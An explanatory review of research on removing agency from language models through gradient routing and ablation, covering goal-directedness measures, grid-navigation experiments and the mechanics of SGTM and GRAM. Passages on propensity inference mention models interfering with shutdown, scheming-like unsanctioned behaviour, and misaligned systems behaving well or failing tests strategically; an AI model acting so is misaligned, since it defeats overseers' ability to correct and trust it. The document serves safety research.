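# Can gradient routing and ablation remove agency from language models?

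## What is agency in a language model, and what would removing it mean?

A language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting, one fragment at a time, how a passage continues. Companies increasingly use these models to build agents, which are systems that accept a task, plan how to do it, and operate software until they finish. AI safety researchers worry about unaligned AI, meaning capable agents with aims their makers did not intend. One response is to give the agent better aims. Another is to remove the model's agency, for example by gradient routing and ablation, on the theory that much of the danger comes from the system acting as a coherent entity that can do things.

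Gradient routing is a training method that lets chosen examples update only chosen parts of a network, so that what the model learns from those examples ends up in a known place. Ablation means deleting or silencing chosen parts. Developers could combine the two by using gradient routing to confine agency to one part of the network, then ablating that part. But people want models that carry out tasks for them, so the plan also needs some reduced form of agency that would still let models do this.

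No known experiment has removed agency in general from a language model. Researchers have removed narrower things, such as knowledge of biology or reward hacking. How much we can learn about agency from those results depends on what agency is and whether anyone could tell that it was gone.

### The machinery

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (2,880 in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI), and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

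A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, a head might bring in the name that a pronoun stands for. MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons work on one token's vector at a time, and each responds to some pattern in the vector by adding a pattern of its own. The values in the neurons and the stream while the model runs are called its activations. Unlike the parameters, which are fixed once training ends, activations change with every text.

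An experimenter can ablate a neuron by setting its output to zero. To ablate a direction in the residual stream, the experimenter replaces the residual stream vector *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, where *v* is a unit vector along the unwanted direction. This removes the component of *h* along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged.

Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs get worse. In pretraining, the long first stage on a vast body of text, the loss for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient records, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Each training step then moves the parameters a little the other way:

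θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. Gradient routing blocks the update to some parameters on some examples.

After pretraining, fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

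### Pillars and dimensions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. It treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Intelligence covers knowledge, memory and reasoning. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another.

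Their criterion for goal-directedness is a broken symmetry, meaning that the system favours one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match the probabilities in its data has no preference, but it would have one if its designers gave one class double weight. A model fresh from pretraining is not goal-directed by this criterion, since it reproduces the distribution of human text. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically make it goal-directed.

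A language model can also become goal-directed through a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a scaffold can write a goal into the prompt before every action, and even an untuned model will then continue the text roughly as a person with that goal would. Ablation can't remove this goal because it is in the prompt, not the weights. Ablation might remove the model's ability to take up a goal from the prompt and act on it, but that would remove much more than a goal.

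Bengio and colleagues argue, but have not shown, that the dangers of losing control require all three pillars of agency (affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness), so eliminating any one would mitigate most of those dangers. Their own design for a non-agentic "Scientist AI" constrains two pillars, because agency is a matter of degree and redundancy is prudent. For ablation, the most natural target is goal-directedness, along with any skills that serve it and little else. Affordances lie largely outside the network, in tools and permissions that an administrator can withdraw without changing any parameters, and intelligence is what users pay for.

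Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cut the subject up differently. They compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and drew out four dimensions, each with grades from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to perceive and change an environment, and a given degree of control earns a higher grade in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity runs from a single aim, pursued directly, up to goals that the system must break into many competing subgoals. Generality is the range of tasks. They graded four systems as examples:

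| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These systems are old by now, but the comparison still clarifies a point that the pillars leave vague. Efficacy is close to affordances, and generality is close to intelligence, but goal complexity differs from goal-directedness. Goal complexity, in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense, is how complicated a goal a system can handle, while goal-directedness, for Bengio and colleagues, is whether it prefers anything at all. A model might execute a forty-step plan on request but have no preference between outcomes when left alone. Many safety engineers would be delighted to have that model. It would still score high on goal complexity,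 so an ablation meant to lower that score would target the wrong property.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that a profile describes a deployed system. Adding tools, memory or a reasoning procedure to the same base model can change its grades considerably. Memory, for instance, lets it carry out sequences of actions over time. So if an ablated model looks less agentic in one deployment, adding more of these components might restore some of the lost agency.

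Both accounts are compatible with a working definition of agency as the capacity to choose actions that achieve goals in varied situations. Goal-directedness is a narrower concept, the degree to which behaviour tends towards an outcome and adjusts when circumstances change.

### What would the scalpel cut?

Ablation needs narrower targets than "agency", and the natural candidates are the skills that agency draws on. The most obvious is planning, which Bengio and colleagues describe as reasoning about which sequence of actions will succeed best. They note that planning can be explicit, as when a chess program searches a tree of moves, or implicit, as when a neural network proposes a good move instantly. Implicit planning is presumably harder to find, because it has no separate search procedure to switch off. Another candidate is the ability to keep track of a goal over many steps. Bengio and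 colleagues say goal-directedness requires a persistent state that holds the choice of what to value. In a language model, that state could be in the text of the conversation as easily as in the activations.

Situational awareness is a system's understanding of its place in the world. For a model, this includes recognizing that it is a model and that someone may be testing it. Bengio and colleagues describe situational awareness as the intersection of all three pillars. Agency also involves the ability to model other people's beliefs and likely reactions, persistence after a setback, and the use of tools such as a browser or command line.

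Nearly all of these have legitimate uses. A tutor has to model the pupil, and a program that checks a long proof has to keep track of where it is in the argument. Researchers use the word entanglement when a wanted and an unwanted capability share internal machinery, and we should expect a lot of it with agency. Bengio and colleagues give some reason for hope by pointing out that a system can model agents scientifically without being one. But that shows only that the separation is possible in some system, and leaves open whether a language model trained in the usual way keeps modeling agents separate from being one.

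### Can do and will do

A model's capabilities are what it can do if someone prompts or trains it to try, while its propensities are what it tends to do in ordinary use. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses toy blocks to distinguish the two.

In one experiment, language models were given a simulated set of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and a command that measured a block's height with random error. The instructions explained that repeated measurements would average the error out. When the whole task was to estimate one block's height, models took a fair number of measurements. When the task was to build the tallest possible two-block tower, which depends only on the blocks' heights, every model took significantly fewer. On a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not use its ability to measure repeatedly,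 even though it remarked, after measuring each block once, that it should probably take several measurements.

Everitt and colleagues turn this into a number. Let R be the score on a task, π the model's actual behaviour, π₀ random behaviour, and π\* the best behaviour available to something with the model's measured capabilities. Then

GD = (E[R under π] − E[R under π₀]) / (E[R under π\*] − E[R under π₀])

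where E means the average. To find the π\* term they recorded the errors that a model made in the height-only task, added errors of that size to the true heights in a simulation, and let the simulation pick the two blocks that looked tallest. Suppose, to invent some figures, that random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's skill would give 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A clumsy model that does its best can score 1.

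The models dated from 2025 or earlier and are well behind today's, so their absolute scores matter little now. The finding that strong performance did not imply strong goal-directedness is more durable. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the entire task, but they did no better than the other models when they had to plan the arrangement and then build it. The ranking of models by goal-directedness also stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which is some evidence that goal-directedness is a trait of the model rather than the task. Discouragement in the prompt lowered performance, and encouragement ("really go for it") raised it, but not to the level the models would have reached by fully using their capabilities.

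If an ablation lowered a model's goal-directedness (GD) but left its ability to measure unchanged, the model would have lost propensity. We could infer little from this about whether the model could still pursue a goal if a user prompted it more forcefully or retrained it.

### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests goal-directed behaviour in GPT-OSS-20B with a navigation task. The model moved a marker up, down, left or right on a square grid, choosing one move at a time. It received the entire grid as text, with symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and its own position. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Because the whole grid was visible, the task required no memory or exploration, and a standard search algorithm could find the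 optimal moves for comparison.

The grids came in five sizes from 7×7 to 15×15 and six densities of wall, from an open floor to a maze with only one route between any two points. For each combination, the team generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each, for 3,000 runs in total. They stopped a run once it reached 1.5 times the optimal length. The main measure, the share of moves that were optimal, fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in full mazes, where only one of the four possible moves is optimal at each step.

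Falling accuracy on harder grids could mean that the model is less capable or less goal-directed there. The more informative experiments therefore held difficulty constant while reflecting each grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it, or swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference over 300 pairs of grids. The model adjusted its moves to the goal's location, as the definition of goal-directedness requires, rather than following a quirk such as a preference for moving right.

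Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run, with 98.7% of its moves optimal. Fetching the key is an instrumental goal, worth pursuing only because it serves another goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When the model had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, it collected the key 67.3% of the time, whereas an indifferent model would do so closer to half the time. The model succeeded slightly less often with the key present (71.4%) than without it (75.5%). The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt did not fully suppress this association.

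This is good evidence that one small model pursues a stated goal flexibly in one toy world, but not that it has agency across varied situations. When the same team hid distant cells behind a fog that lifted as the marker approached, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked pointlessly, bumped into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models reasoned about the next step and hardly at all about past ones. The team could not tell whether this showed a lack of goal-directedness or a lack of skill, and left the foggy version for later work. Even without the fog, they judged behaviour insufficient to establish goal-directedness, because a move that looks wrong may be right given the model's mistaken picture of the grid. They therefore also decoded that picture from the model's activations.

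### Is there anything there to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) hold that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists. They mainly criticize the formal definition that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.

That definition takes up an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett: ascribing a goal to something is justified so far as it helps to predict what the thing does. Picture a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Give the cheese a utility U of +1 and missing it −1. For a mouse that is after cheese with some degree of competence β, the predicted probability of each move is proportional to exp(βU). One then picks the β that best predicts the real mouse and asks how much better the prediction does than a coin toss, using the average logarithm of the probability given to each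 move. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time gets a best prediction of −0.50 against −0.69 for the coin, so its goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that never misses scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. (So does one that wants the cheese badly but cannot smell, which is the confusion between capability and aim that Everitt and colleagues set out to avoid.)

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with cases where a mouse's behavior in a maze doesn't show whether it is pursuing a goal. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering and searching look the same. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every move is optimal. They concede that such cases are largely technical, and that controlling for capability might resolve some of them.

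Their objection from granularity is much harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and cheese tomorrow may or may not satisfy it. Each description fits the behaviour observed so far, but each predicts something different in the next maze. The useless keys are a better example. The records of GPT-OSS-20B's moves fit the description that it pursued the exit and was distracted, but they also fit the description that it pursued the exit and, to a small degree, keys.

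They add that when two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the causal diagram has loops. The computation needed to solve it then grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is the normal case for language-model agents, which work among people and other agents.

They argue that looking inside the system does not help either, because different systems, or different parts of one system, may realise the same goal in quite different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse can be directed towards cheese while registering only something yellow. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two synthetic sorting tasks, and found that a second classifier did no better than chance at telling from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence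 for such a broad claim, since a sorting task is a goal only in a loose sense and, as the two philosophers admit, the failure might lie with the classifier. Reading activations instead of weights might have worked better.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency as a whole. On the account they adopt, an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice by the observer. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having that goal, unless the observer adopts a principle that rules out trivial goals. For a language model, the choice of boundary is especially important. If we draw it around the weights, a pretrained model in a scaffold is a text predictor that someone else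 is steering, but if we include the scaffold and its prompt, the same weights are part of an agent.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system. It instead ranks systems in three classes by how they process information, with genuine agency possible only in the highest. Because this condition is only necessary, it can rule systems out but can't show that a language model that meets it is an agent. It also wouldn't help an engineer decide which examples to label.

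Agency can still be studied if it depends on a reference frame, as velocity does. But physicists have exact rules for translating between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues have yet to define theirs mathematically. Rajcic and Søgaard accept measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, so long as the people who use them state their assumptions. Under their objection, researchers cannot simply claim that a model's agency is gone. They can defend the narrower claim that goal-directedness fell by a given amount, according to a particular measure, on particular tasks and in a particular scaffold.

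### Labelling it and checking that it has gone

Gradient routing requires someone to label the training examples whose effect should go to the removable part of the model, so they have to choose a definition of agency before training starts. Suppose one transcript shows a model booking a flight through a website, another shows it writing a thriller whose villain plots an escape, and a third shows it answering a chess question by working six moves ahead. A labeller who defines agency as acting in the world would mark only the flight, while one who defines it as planning would also mark the chess answer and have to decide whether the villain's plotting counts. They would remove different things from the model, yet both could truthfully report that they had removed what they labelled. Knowledge of virology is easier to label because people can at least agree on most of the textbooks that contain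 it.

Verification is difficult because different propensities can produce the same behaviour, as *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) explains. Suppose a newly trained model interferes with shutdown procedures far less often than other models do. It may have less propensity for self-preservation, or it may have less propensity to meddle with any process that people have set up. In the second case, the model could still act to preserve itself when a threat to its existence does not look like a shutdown. The number of incidents is consistent with both explanations, so the paper proposes varying the circumstances and measuring how the behaviour changes. If the model interferes less when interference can no longer affect the outcome, the behaviour was serving that outcome.

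They applied this approach to 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, with over 600,000 samples, and varied twelve features of the setting. Half of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing a goal (such as a threat of replacement), and half were not (such as irrelevant filler text). The two halves explained about the same amount of the models' unsanctioned behaviour. So a good part of what looks like scheming may have non-strategic causes, and an ablation could reduce it without affecting goal-directedness.

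Unsanctioned behaviour is also rare. In the first versions of their tests, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none, and had to adjust the scenarios to elicit it. A clean record after an ablation is therefore evidence only if the original model misbehaved on the same test. Even then, if researchers tuned the scenario until the original model misbehaved, part of that result is luck, and almost any later change to the model will seem to reduce the misbehaviour.

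The block experiments suggest a better control, which is to test the parts of a task separately from the whole. If an ablated model navigates badly because it can no longer read the grid, it may still be goal-directed. There would be evidence that ablation removed goal-directedness if the model still measured, evaluated and executed as well as before but no longer combined these skills to achieve an outcome.

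But that model would also be useless as an assistant. Everitt and colleagues say they measure directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, not towards goals a model might have acquired in training, and the same is true of the maze. The safety worry is mostly about acquired goals. A model could score near zero on goals its users set and keep others that no one thought to test for. Arghal and colleagues also note that a system with misaligned goals might behave well, or fail a safety-relevant test, because doing so served those goals.

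## How does gradient routing place a capability in chosen parameters?

A developer who has labelled the agentic examples in a training set could leave them out, which is data filtering. The developer could also train the model to do badly on them, but the model might then keep the capability and only stop showing it on similar examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed gradient routing as an alternative to both in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The speaker in a short talk, also titled *Gradient Routing*, described the strategy as letting the model learn the capability while trying to control where in the model it is learned.

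### Changing only the backward pass

A training step has two passes. In the forward pass, the network processes an example and computes its prediction and the loss. In the backward pass, an algorithm called backpropagation starts from the loss and works back towards the input, calculating how much each intermediate value affected the loss. It relies on the chain rule. If a value *v* feeds into several later values *u*, its effect on the loss is a sum with one term for each *u*: the effect of *u* on the loss, times the effect of *v* on *u*. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight α:

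∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ α(v,u) · (∂̃L/∂̃u) · (∂u/∂v)

The tildes mark derivatives computed with these weights. The calculation starts from the loss, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. The developer chooses an α for each connection and each training example. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If α is 0 for a connection, earlier parts of the network don't learn from that example through that connection. A value between 0 and 1 slows that learning, and a negative value reverses it.

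The forward pass contains no α. Every example, labelled or not, therefore runs through the whole network, including the part due for deletion.

In practice Cloud and colleagues put masks on the outputs of a few layers only, and one line of code is enough:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is a layer's vector of activations, `mask` holds one α for each activation, and `detach()` returns the same values but blocks backpropagation through them. With a mask of 0.3, the line adds 0.3 of the activation to 0.7 of the activation, so the next layer's input is unchanged. In the backward pass, only the 0.3 share carries a gradient. Masking adds one multiplication per masked activation, which is negligible next to the network's matrix multiplications. All the examples in a forget set can share one mask.

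### A model with two weights

A minimal example is a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, that predicts *a* + *b*. The right answer is 1, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(1 − *a* − *b*)². The derivative of this loss with respect to either weight is −(1 − *a* − *b*), so a training step increases each weight by the learning rate times the current error. The learning rate is 0.5, both weights start at 0, and we will delete *b* at the end.

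After one ordinary step, both weights are 0.5 and the prediction is perfect. Deleting *b* leaves a prediction of 0.5, or half the skill. Suppose instead that the example carries a label and a mask blocks the gradient to *a*. The error starts at 1, so the first step raises *b* to 0.5. The error is then 0.5, so the second step raises *b* to 0.75, and the third raises it to 0.875. Because *a* has stayed at 0, deleting *b* reduces the prediction to 0.

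| Training | *a* | *b* | Prediction | Prediction without *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three routed steps | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Three routed steps, then one unlabelled | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| One unlabelled step, then three routed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

An unlabelled step is an ordinary one that updates both weights. The bottom two rows use the same four steps in different orders but end with very different amounts of skill in *a*. This difference is why absorption occurs and why timing matters.

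### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues applied gradient routing to language models with a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter transformer trained to write simple children's stories. The forget set, about a fifth of the data, was every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals.

To expand the network, the researchers added 64 randomly initialized neurons to the MLP in each of the first five of its eight layers. To route, they trained the whole network from scratch on all the stories. On tokens typical of the forget stories, the new neurons received the full gradient, and the original neurons in those five layers received a reduced or reversed one. To ablate, they deleted the new neurons. The rest of the network had trained alongside those neurons and did worse without them, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 stories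 from the retain set. Two or fewer fine-tuning steps were usually enough.

Each token's mask depended on how much more often the token occurred in forget stories than in the others. "Tree" occurred about 100 times per 10,000 tokens in forget stories and never in the others, so it got the strongest mask, with an α of −0.75 on the original neurons. "Bird" occurred 73 times per 10,000 tokens in forget stories and 19 in the others, so it got an intermediate α, which works out to about 0.27. "The" was common in all the stories and kept an α of 1.

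If *a* in the toy model has a negative α, such as −0.75, every labelled step pushes *a* the wrong way while *b* grows to compensate, and training settles at *b* = 4 and *a* = −3. The complete model still predicts 1. With *b* deleted it predicts −3, which is much worse than the 0 predicted by a model that has never seen the example. A developer who looked only at the error after deletion might conclude that the removal was very thorough, but the remaining weight still encodes the answer, with the wrong sign.

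Cloud and colleagues worried about such a "tug of war" between the old neurons and the new ones, but their preliminary measurements suggest that it was not the main cause of the higher loss. Compared with a model never trained on forget stories, the ablated model had a higher loss on the tokens in those stories that the masks had not covered and a lower loss on the tokens they had, which is the reverse of what a tug of war should produce. They still regard the learning dynamics as an open question. When they later routed 20 virology words in a larger model, they used an α so close to zero (−5 × 10⁻⁸) that the original neurons didn't learn from those tokens.

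It is hard to think of a similar word list for agency, because words like "next", "try" and "instead" appear when an agent revises its plan, but also in recipes and apologies. Cloud and colleagues expect that some problems will need routing by whole sequences instead of single tokens, and they say that how to choose data for localizing broad capabilities is an open problem.

### Absorption

Routing a few examples seems to affect others too. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model with masks that, whenever the next token was "California", blocked the gradient to all but one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the token most closely aligned with that dimension, but "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ranked near the top, even though only "California" had been routed.

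To explain such results, Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption. In their account, routing some labelled data to a region creates features there that are useful for a broader task. Because routing leaves the forward pass unchanged, those features also improve predictions on related, unlabelled data. With less error to correct, the rest of the network gets little training signal to learn the same features.

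The toy model goes through the same stages. Three routed steps put 0.875 of the skill into *b*. When an unlabelled example follows, *b* contributes to the prediction, so the error is only 0.125. Each weight rises by half the error, so *a* gains 0.0625 instead of the 0.5 it would have gained if the unlabelled example had come first. *b* rises to 0.9375, which fits Cloud and colleagues' suggestion that absorption may strengthen the features that cause it. A forum post, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, describes unlabelled samples as following "the path of least resistance". That image is fair, but in the toy model both weights receive the same gradient, and absorption happens because that gradient is small.

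This account depends on *b* being active when the unlabelled example arrives. In DEMix, an earlier modular design, each MLP expert processes only the data of its own domain. An unlabelled forget example goes to the general expert, and the forget expert is switched off. In the toy model, the prediction would then be just *a*, which is 0, so *a* would rise by the full 0.5. Features in one DEMix expert can't stop another from learning them, because the two experts never process the same example. Cloud and colleagues saw no absorption in DEMix, which supports their explanation.

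Absorption is still a hypothesis. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found supporting evidence in the size of the gradients that reach each part of a network, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the explanation would survive direct investigation. The toy model can't settle this, because its unlabelled example is identical to its labelled ones, which guarantees that features learned from the labelled examples are active on the unlabelled one. For absorption to work on agency, features learned from labelled transcripts of, say, a model booking flights would also have to be active on an unlabelled story about a villain's escape. If they are not, they will not reduce the error on that story, and the rest of the network will learn to plan escapes.

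Absorption could also remove skills that the developer wants to keep. Suppose the developer wants the model to learn from an unlabelled example, such as a long proof, that uses the same planning features as the unwanted skill. The deletable part of the network already supplies most of what the example requires, so the rest learns little, and deletion removes the wanted skill along with the unwanted one. The mechanism doesn't distinguish between a forget example that was left unlabelled and a retain example that uses similar features.

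The opposite problem is that part of a network can acquire a capability without being updated on any examples of it. Cloud and colleagues found this in an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and redraws it from that code. An ordinary autoencoder trained only on the handwritten digits 5–9 produced codes from which a decoder could redraw 0–4 just as accurately, with an average error of 0.08 per pixel for both groups. Presumably a code that can represent the strokes of an 8 can also represent a 3. To separate the two groups, they routed 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other, and also penalized large values in the code. Redrawing 0–4 from the half assigned to 5–9 then gave an error of 0.32.

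Planning may well be more like strokes than like virology. Proofs, recipes, chess commentary and computer code involve putting steps in a useful order, and few people would label them as agentic. Masks control which examples update a parameter, but not what else the parameter becomes useful for. Data filtering has the same limitation, and better labels would not remove it.

### Masking parameters instead of activations

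Shilov and colleagues redesigned the method as Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) and changed where the mask goes. Ignoring some constants, an MLP computes *W*₂*f*(*W*₁*x*). The weights *W*₁ produce the inputs to its neurons, *f* turns those inputs into activations, and the weights *W*₂ map the activations back to the residual stream. Cloud and colleagues masked the activations, which stops a forget example from changing the *W*₁ weights of the masked neurons but has two side effects.

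Masking the gradient at the neurons' activations has two unwanted effects. First, forget examples still update *W*₂, because its gradient depends on the activations and on the gradient arriving from later layers, and the mask changes neither. Second, earlier layers no longer receive the part of the gradient that would have come back through the masked neurons, so their updates leave out much of those layers' effect on the output.

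SGTM computes every gradient normally, then sets the gradients of the retain parameters to zero just before the update. The forget parameters therefore receive the same gradient they would without a mask. Because this is less disruptive, Shilov and colleagues could apply it in every layer, and to attention as well as the MLPs. In their largest model, which had 254 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia, the forget part of each layer was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. Everything else belonged to the retain part by default.

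They also made the model practise without the part it was going to lose. On examples that carry a retain label, SGTM sets the forget parameters to zero during the forward pass, so that the remaining parameters have to make the prediction on their own. This gives three rules:

| Label | Forward pass | Parameters that the example updates |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Whole network | Forget part only |
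| None | Whole network | All |
| Retain | Forget part set to zero | Retain part only |

The rule for retain examples limits the excessive absorption described above, since wanted skills can no longer depend on the forget part. But it also makes mislabelling a forget example as retain more harmful. If this happens in the toy model after three routed steps, the error is 1 because *b* is silenced, and *a* rises by 0.5, eight times as much as if the example had no label.

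Shilov and colleagues therefore intend the retain label only for examples that a classifier is confident about. In their Wikipedia experiment, which aimed to remove knowledge of biology, they gave the label to a random 10% of the non-biology articles and left the other 90% unlabelled.

The size of the forget part also involves a trade-off. Under full masking, the model can learn biology from labelled articles only in a very small fraction of its parameters, and it learns slowly. Before any deletion, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing. Shilov and colleagues reduced that gap to 30% by enlarging the forget part and letting biology articles update some shared parameters, but this made the removal weaker. The model's poorer biology before deletion matters little if the developer plans to release only the ablated model.

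Even then, absorption works only if the forget part can do the job well, and a small one might not. If *b* in the toy model could not grow beyond 0.5, half the error would remain however many labelled examples the model trained on, and the next unlabelled example would push *a* up by 0.25 instead of 0.0625. Sixty-four neurons and an attention head per layer may be enough for the biology in Wikipedia, but no one knows how many a model needs to pursue a goal across varied situations.

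### One core and several modules

Roland and colleagues wanted to withhold different capabilities from different users. A virologist might get a model that knows virology but not hacking, and a security team the reverse. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each combination of capabilities. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), instead trains one network with a large shared core and a small module for each sensitive domain. The domains in their main experiment were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialized or private body of code.

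Each layer's MLP becomes a sum:

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

*E*₁ is the core, which is always on. The other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core had 6,400 neurons and each module had 640. During training, labels determine which modules are active. Afterwards, the developer switches on the modules that a given user is allowed to use.

When a batch of training text comes from a sensitive domain, the core and that domain's module both take part in the forward pass. The module always learns from the batch, while the core learns from it with a probability that Roland and colleagues call auxiliary spread, or p_as. So GRAM deliberately lets some sensitive material into the core, the part that stays. In the toy model, if training steps are small, the share of the skill that ends up in *a* is p/(1 + p), where p is the auxiliary spread. The share is zero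 at p = 0, a quarter at p = ⅓ and half at p = 1.

Roland and colleagues accept this leakage because the core learns useful information from the sensitive text. To measure the tradeoff, they convert each loss into the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce it. When they raised p_as from 0 to 1 on a set of children's stories, this fraction rose from 0.90 to 0.97 for general material and from 0.88 to 1.04 for domains whose modules were on. It also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 for domains whose modules were off, which means the removal became much weaker. They recommend setting p_as between 0.3 and 0.5.

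The core always learns from general text, and with a probability called core robustness, or p_cr, one randomly chosen module is also active and learns from it. If p_cr is 0, the modules are never trained on general text, and switching one on lowers general performance from 0.98 to 0.87. If p_cr is 1, the core is never trained without a module and becomes dependent on the modules, so general performance without them falls to 0.79. At intermediate values, general performance is about 0.93 with or without a module. The auxiliary factor, p_af, controls how often training draws on each sensitive domain. Roland and colleagues set it to 3 or 4 in the main experiment, where the four domains together had only 1% as much text as the core.

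On unlabeled text, GRAM turns on every module and updates everything, as absorption requires. In that setting, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module to 1.25% of the width of an ordinary MLP to get good results.

Routing can also fail because of how training is implemented. To save memory, engineers often divide a large batch into small ones, add up the gradients and make a single update. If the small batches have different routes, their gradients mix in the total, and a virology module learns from general text. Roland and colleagues solved this by running each module that should not learn on detached copies of its parameters. The outputs are the same, and gradients still pass through the module to earlier layers, but its parameters accumulate none. Cloud and colleagues' line of code detaches activations instead, which also stops gradients from reaching earlier layers. In a test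 with 200 million parameters, Roland and colleagues' correction raised performance on the retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left performance on the removed ones almost unchanged.

Adam, the most widely used optimizer, can also interfere with routing. It divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients, so if a mask halves all of a parameter's gradients, the update stays about the same size. Adam also carries momentum from earlier steps, which can move a parameter whose current gradient is zero. SGTM and GRAM give each part of the network its own optimizer. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead bases Adam's estimate of gradient size on what the gradients would have been without routing.

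### Why routing has to start early

In the bottom row of the toy table, an unlabelled example comes first. Both weights go to 0.5 and the error falls to zero. The three routed steps that follow change nothing, because with no error there is no gradient for the mask to direct. Labels therefore have to be available while the network is learning something, because routing cannot move what the network has already learned.

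*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) says that gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM all require training from scratch and do not apply to a model whose knowledge is already spread through its parameters. Anyone who wants to use them to remove agency would therefore have to train a new model rather than modify an existing one. They would have to label agency in the pretraining corpus before a very expensive training run, and start again if their definition proved wrong.

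Routing can also control where an already trained model stores what it learns next. A developer can freeze the existing parameters, add two adapters (small sets of new parameters), and route the unwanted part of any further training to one adapter, which is later deleted. Ward and colleagues do this with reward hacking. Deleting the adapter removes at most what the further training put there, because everything the model could do before is still in the frozen parameters.

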